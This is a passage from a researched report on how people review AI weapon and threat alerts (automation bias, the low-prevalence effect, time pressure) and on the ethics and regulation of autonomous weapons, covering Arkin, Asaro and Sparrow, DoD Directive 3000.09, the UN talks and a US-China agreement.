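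*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets became rare, people were much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat exaggerated.

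The effect also occurs in radiologists' everyday work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers during screening than when six of them read the same 100 cases as a separate set, in which half the cases had cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30 percent for radiologists. If a reviewer missed 30 percent of real alerts, the share of attackers caught in the example would fall to about 67 percent.

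The software makes the reviewer's work easier in one respect, because he is looking for one alert in 106 rather than one person in 100,000. But feedback may make it harder. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. A guard who hears after every dismissed alert that the person was harmless gets similar feedback, and may dismiss the next alert more readily.

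Frequent false alarms can also make people stop responding, which is often called alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers who set thresholds very low to minimize misses. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly and less often. A policy of forwarding anything that might be a gun can therefore lead operators to miss real guns.

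Reducing false alarms does not necessarily restore people's attention to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds, both when the sounds were fairly reliable and when they were not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed collision warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. People's responses may depend on whether they can easily see the hazard themselves. A driver is already watching the road, but someone reviewing a robot's alerts may have no other view of the scene.

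### Too little time to check

Time pressure makes people worse at spotting threats. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife. Participants had to uncover the image piece by piece with a mouse. Those with 5 seconds detected threats less well and looked at less of each bag before declaring it safe.

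For half of the bags, people had an automated aid that indicated whether there was a threat and was right 85 percent of the time. The aid made performance worse overall because it was not accurate enough to improve on what people could do alone. A buyer therefore needs to compare an aid's accuracy with that of the guards who will use it.

People may also rely more on a machine when they are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased experts' reliance on the AI. It did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The earlier research that the researchers review is mixed, and in some experiments people relied less on automation when time was short.

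All of these tests allowed more time than a bodyguard may have. A running attacker may leave him two and a half seconds, which is half the shorter limit in the luggage test and about a third of the shorter limit at West Point. Someone who has to see an alert, look at the picture and approve a response in that time can hardly check the alert.

### What helps

One remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw it first.

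Most of this benefit disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice and could reconsider. At that stage, 43.2 percent of them gave the right answer, against 34.2 percent of those who had seen the advice from the start, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was right, people who had seen its advice did better than those who judged first.

The reviewer's first judgment therefore needs to affect the decision. A security team could record it and call in another person whenever it differs from the software's, instead of letting the reviewer quietly change his mind. The team would also have to mix in pictures that the software had not flagged, because reviewers who saw only flagged pictures would know the software's verdict even if its label and score were hidden.

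Some of these extra pictures could contain known weapons. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. The students found more of these rare targets when 50 displays with feedback were added, either scattered among 250 ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance.

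The test targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues used two different targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the test displays, so practice with pistols may do little to help people detect knives. An earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, increased false alarms. A security team would also have to make sure that it could never send armed officers to a real place because of a test picture.

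Becker and colleagues list several plausible remedies that have failed to remove the effect: forcing people to wait before answering, showing them which parts of a picture they have not looked at, and filming them while they search. Having two people search the same picture has produced mixed results.

The evidence for training is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets did well, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. More experienced radiologists and pathologists relied less on wrong advice, yet the passport officers gained nothing measurable from their daily work. Practice on a system's known mistakes, which the Patriot crews never had, is likely to help more than a general lecture on AI. Reviewers of weapon alerts could study the phones and umbrellas their detector has wrongly flagged and the real weapons it has missed.

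Catching an error is useless if someone later acts on the same alert. At Kenwood High School, three officials correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal reported it afterwards and the police came anyway. This evidence comes from one incident rather than an experiment, but the fault is clear and easy to fix. A cancellation should change the alert on every screen where it appears, including any copy a recipient has opened, and the system should block anyone from forwarding it as if it were still active.

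A reviewer who keeps 95 percent of correct alerts still wrongly cancels one in twenty of them. The software should therefore be able to raise a new alert about the same person if it gets a new picture, and the new alert should show the earlier picture and the reason for the cancellation.

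## The arguments for and against letting a machine decide who is a threat

People who check a machine's alerts need time and still miss some mistakes, so letting the machine decide alone may seem simpler. Whether that is defensible depends largely on what the machine does after judging someone a threat. Most of the philosophical literature is about killing in war, and several of its arguments lose their force if the machine can only send a message to a guard.

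### Alert, warning, restraint and lethal force

A machine that has judged someone to be a threat can respond in four ways. The table shows how each would affect a harmless man with a phone who runs toward a politician.

| Response | What happens to the man | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A guard looks at him | Yes, if the guard checks before acting |
| Warning | A loudspeaker orders him to stop, and people stare or panic | Mostly |
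| Restraint | A robot blocks him, grabs him or knocks him down | Partly, since injuries last |
| Lethal force | He dies | No |

Organisations already let machines raise alerts. The false alarm at Kenwood High School showed that even an alert can lead to drawn guns if the people who receive it treat it as fact. A robot that loudly warns a crowd about a gun may also start a stampede.

Opinions differ most about using robots to restrain people. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, suggests that suspects may face less risk of injury if robots help the police carry out arrests and searches more safely. The Policing Project, which works on police accountability in the United States, wants a moratorium on robots that use force, lethal or not. It argues that American police forces lack effective oversight and that there is too little research on how such robots affect people. These positions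 are compatible, because a robot might restrain someone more gently than frightened officers would, but a badly supervised police force might still use it on people who did not need to be restrained.

### Arkin's argument that a robot has no life to defend

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for armed robots that decide for themselves. Soldiers who are unsure what they are looking at may shoot first, because waiting could get them killed. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, and its commander can accept losing it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot can therefore hold its fire until it has identified its target, and could kill fewer harmless people than soldiers do. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he starts from the rule that an armed robot may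 never fire on its own, then builds on that rule using the laws of war.

Much of his grim evidence about soldiers concerns anger rather than fear. In a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq said they had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. The angriest were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone. Because kicking a prisoner is an act of cruelty rather than a mistaken judgment about a threat, the cases in which soldiers killed Afghan civilians for coming too close to a checkpoint are better evidence for his premise.

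Machines feel no fear or anger, but they also feel no pity. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons would make killing more routine and erode the moral constraints on the people who use them.

A robot's owner decides whether it can be sacrificed. Ukrainian troops lost six robots trying to reach one trapped soldier, so some armies accept such losses. A police department with a single expensive robot might prefer software that protects the machine.

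The more damaging objection is that remote control brings much the same benefit. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, points out that an operator in a safe place does not need to shoot first either. Asaro (2012) adds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that if software could tell civilians from soldiers better than people can, it could advise the operator, who would still make the decision.

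A robot feels no fear, but its distant operator is still under stress, according to an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, and may be afraid for colleagues who are closer to the suspect. Keeping officers safe can also make it too easy to use force. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, called this fairly reasonable in such exceptional danger, but worried that the low risk to officers would tempt police to use robots this way in ordinary cases.

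Arkin's argument works only if waiting endangers nobody except the robot. That is often true in reconnaissance, but in close protection waiting also endangers the politician.

Asaro discusses police robots in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) and in a draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016). In the draft he argues that a robot has no right to use violence in self-defence, because it is an object and can only be damaged. It could use force only to protect a person. A robot bodyguard would therefore have the best reason to use force when a person is in danger, which is also when it has the least time to make sure the threat is real.

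Arkin acknowledges that the technology still has "daunting problems", including how to tell combatants from noncombatants and how to make clear who is responsible.

### Attacks that are too fast for people

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to understand them in time. If a machine can respond correctly and nothing slower would work, refusing to let it decide means accepting the attack. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but expects the pressure to use them to grow. He adds that the radio link to a human supervisor is an obvious target for the enemy, and that once one country has weapons that work without supervision, all the others will want them. This is a good prediction of what armies will do, but it doesn't show that they should do it.

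The argument from speed fits anti-tank missiles well, as active protection systems show. It fits drone swarms less well than people often suppose, because the difficulty is more their number than their speed. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that comes into view a kilometre away takes 50 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for a person to consider it. If twenty come together, the same person has two and a half seconds for each.

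One person could instead judge the swarm as a whole, then let the machine decide which interceptor chases which drone. Twenty drones converging on a stage are much stronger evidence of an attack than one drone hovering beside it, so the threat may be easiest to judge when people are most overloaded. The person still has to check that the drones are not part of a planned light show.

Speed also creates a danger when both sides automate. Asaro compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, in the Dow Jones share index. Two automated defences that each treated the other's reaction as an attack might start a fight before anyone on either side had decided to.

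### Experiments on human decisions to shoot

Defenders of letting machines judge threats often point out that people make terrible mistakes too. In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in New York were looking for a rape suspect when they saw Amadou Diallo, an immigrant from West Africa, in the doorway of his apartment building. They ordered him not to move, and he reached into his pocket. They fired 41 shots and hit him 19 times. Diallo was unarmed, and a court later acquitted all four officers.

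Diallo's death led Correll, Park and colleagues, in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), to test whether a man's race affects the decision to shoot him. They built a simple video game in which Black and White men appeared suddenly in parks, stations and streets. Each man held a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, a wallet or a drink can, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players lost twice as many points for failing to shoot an armed man as for shooting an unarmed one.

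In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds for each decision and pressed the wrong button in about 4 percent of trials. They shot armed men faster if the men were Black, and decided not to shoot unarmed men faster if the men were White. In the second, players had only 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in their mistakes:

| Average errors per 20 men of each kind | White men | Black men |
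|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 2.40 (12%) | 3.29 (16%) |
| Did not shoot an armed man | 2.46 (12%) | 1.48 (7%) |

These results exclude six pictures that confused an unusual number of players. When those pictures were included, the difference for unarmed men was no longer statistically significant, though the overall pattern held. The players could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. In a later experiment, Black and White members of the public showed similar bias. Among students, the size of the bias varied with how strongly they thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, not with their own prejudice.

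*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 237 police officers, 124 of them from Denver, with 127 Denver civilians. The officers were better at telling armed from unarmed men. Civilians again had a lower threshold for deciding to shoot Black men. Officers from around the country showed no such difference, and Denver officers showed a small one that was not quite statistically significant. But all the groups showed racial bias in how fast they responded. Denver officers took an average of 653 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man and 637 for an unarmed White man.

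The contrast between police and civilians is less firm than it sounds, because the overall test for a difference in threshold bias among the three groups was not significant. Later work has not settled where the bias appears. Sadler, Correll and colleagues found that officers were quicker to correctly shoot armed Black men than armed men of other groups. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men but showed no such difference for unarmed men.

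Training seems to change where officers look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that among elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects, the share of glances at the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18 to 71 percent.

This helps the case for machines less than it first seems to, because human errors do not show that a machine would make fewer. Somebody would have to test both on the same scenes. The game also made threats artificially easy to define. Every man with a gun was a threat, so the experiments tested how well people detect guns under pressure. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* notes that a gun is only one factor in judging danger. Half of the men in the game were armed, a far higher share than police officers meet.

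Software has one advantage. If people go wrong by setting a lower threshold for judging Black men to be threats, designers can give a machine a single threshold for everyone, and auditors can check it. A single threshold does not guarantee equal error rates, though. Asaro mentions automatic taps that fail to register dark-skinned hands, and a camera could have a similar weakness.

A simpler way to reduce errors may also be to give people more time to decide. Players who had 850 milliseconds made about a third as many errors as those who had 630. The two groups differed in other ways, including how the researchers paid them, but the extra fifth of a second probably accounts for much of the difference. Sending a remotely controlled robot to the doorway could give an officer several minutes to decide.

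### Intent, context and appearance

Asaro's main argument against police robots is that a camera cannot record intent. A detector might learn to recognise guns, but toy guns can look real. Almost anything can also be a weapon, including a hammer, a crutch or an oxygen tank, though people rarely use these things that way. A deaf man may fail to obey an order he cannot hear, and someone in a panic attack may behave much like an attacker. Asaro argues that judging such people takes an understanding of the situation that machines lack.

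People also have to infer intent from appearances, and some of their inferences are absurd. Asaro gives the example of the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Defence experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle while he lay face down as a sign that he intended to get up and fight.

The technical part of the objection is also partly out of date. In 2016 Asaro thought it nearly impossible for any foreseeable machine to follow an encounter as it unfolded, and hard for one to tell which spoken words were threats. Current models that combine pictures and language can do a fair amount of both. One might well recognize that an old man is leaning on his stick, or that the "gun" is on a shelf in a toy shop. But as the tests of everyday visual questions showed, these models still misread pictures too often for a life to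 depend on a single answer.

A camera image doesn't show all the relevant facts. A guard may know, for example, that the man by the stage argued with the organisers that morning. A protection team can give software some of this information, such as the names and faces of its own plain-clothes officers, but nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. People fill the gaps by asking questions. An officer who asks "What have you got there?" learns more from the answer than from a sharper image, and a robot with a loudspeaker could ask too. This objection is therefore weaker against a machine that can talk and wait than against one that must decide from a single image.

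Asaro makes a further argument that would still apply if models improved. Even an excellent estimate that a man will probably attack is not knowledge that he will, and it may not justify an irreversible act. But a human guard also has only an estimate, so if uncertainty alone ruled out lethal force, it would rule it out for him too. To object only to machines, Asaro needs a reason why it matters whether a person or a machine makes the uncertain judgment.

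### Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly take the blame

Sparrow asks who would be guilty if an autonomous aircraft, knowing exactly what it was doing, bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons to surrender. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers of the machine's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
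3. The commander is not responsible, because he did not control which target the machine chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

The last step follows if the premises are true. Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that an army owes its enemies, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a weapon that would typically do so.

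His discussion of punishment raises a problem for supporters of such machines. A machine that could really suffer might be a fit object of punishment, but its owners would then have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, so sending it in a soldier's place would no longer spare them that loss.

Most critics dispute the premise about the commander. They argue that an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, even though he did not choose where each one fell. Sparrow replies that a weapon that picks its own targets is different from one whose shells scatter. He compares the self-targeting weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control and too immature to be held responsible himself.

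Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies already spread responsibility through the chain of command, so there is no need to find a single culprit. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a senior enough person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". The person's consent removes part of the unfairness, but whether the arrangement would satisfy a victim's family depends on whether the general who signed ever faces consequences. *Just War and Robots' Killings* also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing from his own assumptions instead of simply counting the lives that robots might save.

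The critics have the stronger argument about the machines in use today, and Sparrow largely agrees, since he says existing systems are comparable to other long-range weapons. A detector has no reasons of its own, and particular people chose its training pictures, its threshold and the place where it works. A commander who knows that it misjudges one person in 1,000 can foresee that it will harm someone, even if he cannot foresee whom. He can also be held responsible for sending it somewhere nobody has tested it.

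The practical danger is almost the reverse of the one Sparrow describes, because many people could be blamed and each can point to another. This happened in the dispute over who should have caught the outdated data behind the Minab school strike. Keeping a person in the loop does not solve this problem. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is still to blame if he fires because his display wrongly labeled another aircraft as a foe. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in almost that position.

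### Asaro's right to have a person decide

Asaro would object to a machine that kills on its own judgment even if it made fewer mistakes than people and its owner accepted all the blame. He argues that taking a life lawfully requires someone to consider whether it is right to take this life in these circumstances. Applying a rule is not enough, because rules have gaps and judging includes asking whether the rule fits. Although a machine can sort people into categories, it cannot take responsibility for having considered them. He concludes that there is a duty not to let machines start using lethal force on their own.

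He contrasts this with speed cameras. A camera treats every fast driver alike, including one taking a woman in labour to hospital. That driver can explain himself afterwards and have the fine cancelled, but someone who has been killed cannot appeal. The four responses also differ in how far a mistake can be undone. Someone can correct an alert or apologise for a warning, but an injury during restraint is already partly irreversible.

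Other critics object on grounds of human dignity. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Christof Heyns, the UN's former investigator of unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

It is unclear exactly what the dignity argument adds, since a man killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away was not considered as an individual either. Sparrow returned to the question in *Robots and Respect* and concluded that the theoretical case against autonomous weapons is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though strong enough to support a ban. A 2016 reply with the same main title argues that, where respect is concerned, there is no real moral difference between these weapons and ones that armies already accept.

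Asaro's position is hardest to defend when the machine is clearly better than people. Suppose that human guards would wrongly kill two people a year and the machine only one. Requiring a human decision then means one more wrongful death a year, and that person had rights too. Asaro's answer is that the machine should advise the guards, who would then make fewer mistakes. Experiments on advice suggest that the guards would get only part of the benefit, because people reject some good advice and accept some bad. If they had only half a second to decide, they could not use the advice at all. Anyone who still sides with Asaro has to believe that a human decision is worth some additional deaths. A reasonable person can hold that view, provided they state it openly.

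No such machine exists for judging human threats, so nobody faces this choice yet. But Asaro's principle already applies to decisions made by people. He says a legitimate decision needs a trained person who has enough time and information and who answers for the result. Someone who presses "approve" on a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". By that standard, a 20-second check that a target is male is as inadequate as no check at all.

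### One fault in a whole fleet

If a guard mistakes an umbrella for a weapon, the guard at the next gate may still judge it correctly, but a thousand robots running the same software would probably all make the same mistake. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists "operational failures cascading at machine speed" among the military's concerns about autonomous weapons, and the concern applies equally to robots that patrol shopping centres.

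An average error rate does not show how likely it is that every guard or robot will make the same mistake. Suppose a new umbrella with a rifle-like handle goes on sale, and each of 1,000 guards encounters one. If each guard independently has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a rifle, about ten will, and the number will almost always fall between 1 and 20. If the guards are replaced with 1,000 identical robots, and there is a 1 percent chance that their shared software has this fault, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

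People's errors are not fully independent either. In the second of Correll's 2002 experiments, more than 90 percent of players shot at one particular image of an unarmed Black man, apparently because something in the picture misled them. Officers who attend the same course or share the same stereotype can make the same mistakes, as the Patriot crews did.

After a robot misjudges a threat, its maker can correct the software once and send the update to every robot that night, while a police force has to retrain its officers one by one. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake quickly, and false alarms are much easier to notice than missed threats. A person who discovers that the robots overlook a knife held in a certain way can exploit this at every site they guard. An update can also introduce a new fault in every robot, so owners would do better to try it on a few first.

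The harm from a mistaken threat judgment depends heavily on how the robot responds. Suppose a thousand robots mistook umbrellas for weapons on the same morning. False alerts would annoy the guards, who would soon report the fault to the manufacturer, but robots that tackled people would injure many of them before anyone could send a correction.

### The arguments in four cases

The case for letting a machine decide is strongest when a small drone enters the closed airspace above a rally and heads for the stage. The machine destroys an object, not a person, so Asaro's principle hardly applies, and he is willing to discuss exemptions for systems such as missile defences. Responsibility is reasonably clear if a named officer switches the system on for that event. The pilot's intent remains unknown, but catching the drone in a net does little damage if the pilot meant no harm. A fault shared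 by many interceptors might bring down a hundred harmless drones, which would be expensive but tolerable. The case is weaker if the interceptor carries explosives over a crowd, or if the target might be a police drone that nobody has registered with the system.

In the case of the running man with a phone, speed favours the machine, but almost everything else counts against letting it shoot. If it waited, as Arkin argues a robot can, the politician would be exposed. A detector may mistake the phone for a pistol, and human players with about half a second to decide shot between 12 and 16 percent of unarmed men. Since both are so unreliable, it makes more sense to choose a response that does not depend on knowing whether the man is armed. Asaro suggests that a robot could stand between an attacker and his target or take hold of the weapon before using violence. Moving the politician behind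 a screen is better still, because it protects her whether the man has a pistol or a phone. A robot could reasonably start moving her by itself if engineers had shown that it would not crush her. That rules out a machine like Unitree's H2-X, which people are supposed to keep metres away from.

A man opens fire in a shopping centre, and an off-duty police officer in jeans draws her pistol and aims at him. A perfect gun detector would mark both as threats, and a robot that shot armed people would be as likely to kill the officer as the attacker. In Correll's game, shooting her would have earned ten points. Better gun detection therefore does not solve the problem. A human officer arriving at that moment might easily shoot her too, but a general appeal to human error does not solve it either.

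It would help to know who fired first, whom each person is aiming at and who the officer is. A model with video of the whole scene might get the first two right. A transmitter could identify the officer, as IFF identifies aircraft, but she may have left it at home, and a missing reply should not mark her as an enemy, just as it should not have marked the Tornado as one. Even a warning is risky, because if the robot orders everyone to drop their guns, the officer may obey and the murderer may not. An immediate alert with live video, showing two armed people without labelling either as the attacker, would help the arriving officers and leave the judgment to them.

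Police order a man to freeze, and he puts his hand inside his jacket. He may be reaching for a gun, or he may be frightened, speak little English and think they want to see his identification. This is close to what happened to Diallo, and Arkin's argument is most persuasive in such cases. If only a robot is standing in front of the man, nobody has to decide whether to shoot before seeing what is in his hand. If he pulls out a gun and fires, the police lose a machine. The robot can repeat the order in another language or tell him to put his hand on the wall, and his reaction will be better evidence of his intent than the first movement was.

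None of that requires the robot to decide whether he is a threat, and an officer could do it all by remote control. Letting software make that judgment could even bring back the danger that the robot had removed. If the software flashed "gun, 90%" to armed officers behind a nearby car while the man was still pulling out his wallet, they might shoot him before the robot had finished speaking.

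## Rules, technical limits and responsibility

If the officers behind the car shot the man because their screen showed "gun, 90%", the applicable rules would depend on their employer, the country and whether the software was part of a weapon. The American military has a detailed directive on autonomous weapons, and police in the EU must follow the AI Act. Most American police are bound only by the general law on force and detention, which predates this software.

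### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The main error it is meant to prevent is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target. This definition excludes many mistakes made in choosing targets. If planners choose a school because an old database lists it as a barracks, a strike on the school is not an unintended engagement, because they intended to hit that building.

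The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for an hour might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of its targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the rule more strictly, as requiring that people be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the directive's definitions, which treat weapons with an operator override as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

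The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. This reasoning has some merit, since one sentence has to cover both a missile interceptor that reacts in milliseconds and a drone that searches for tanks. But the rule sets no minimum time or amount of information for a decision, so it is difficult to show that anyone has broken it.

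The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, but only if their targets are equipment. The exemption may cover an automatic turret that shoots down drones over a base, but not one that shoots intruders. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

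Even the limits on time and area leave hard cases. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If the tanks drove at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Any tank the drones found in that area might belong to another force.

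### Whether anyone enforces it

The directive binds the Pentagon and the armed forces, and enforcement is mostly internal. Officials can refuse to approve a weapon, and commanders can discipline people who misuse one. Congress must be notified of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and must receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

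Sources disagree about whether the central requirement still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in early March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" it. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy when it updated its briefing later that month, and its account is probably more reliable.

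President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the deadline passed in early September without a published replacement. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and creates no right enforceable in court. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that this puts accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

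In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, provided a rare outside look at how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of guidelines from 2021, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

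Congress may turn some of this policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The register would be especially useful because near misses are far more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text still does not specify what human judgment would involve.

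The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the administration cut by two-thirds. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had not yet passed Congress and that its future was uncertain.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

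Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Kahn and colleagues quote a clause on the human check from an earlier draft, dated May 2025, which tells states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A state could satisfy that clause with a short training course or with a complete redesign of its operators' screens.

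The conference ended on 21 November by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

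About 100 countries supported binding rules, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven that formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would leave most missile defence unaffected but ban a turret that fires at anyone who approaches a fence.

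The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine took this position even though it is fighting for survival and has more reason than most countries to want weapons that work without a radio link.

The United States argues against a ban because automatic identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Existing law already applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But those duties require case-by-case judgments, which investigators usually examine after people have died. A ban on machines that target people could stop such a weapon before anyone used it.

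The harder problem for a treaty is checking compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones would not show whether they need a person's approval to attack, because a change of settings may let the same drone choose its own targets. Records of target selection would help, but a state at war would probably be unwilling to share them.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. Governments made the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions outside the consensus system. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either, and in 2025 five European countries that feared Russia decided to leave the mine treaty. A treaty without the main military powers might still pressure manufacturers and smaller armies, but it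 would not bind the countries whose weapons worry people most.

### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

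A sentry turret could fire at one man by itself under the narrower reading, since shooting one man is not a major military action, but not under the broader one. Bessent also said that no major operation should begin without a human involved. A general who ordered an offensive and then let machines choose every target would meet that condition.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The quoted wording does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

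In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' summaries recorded the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The commitment was much narrower, but each government could quote the other's summary.

### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

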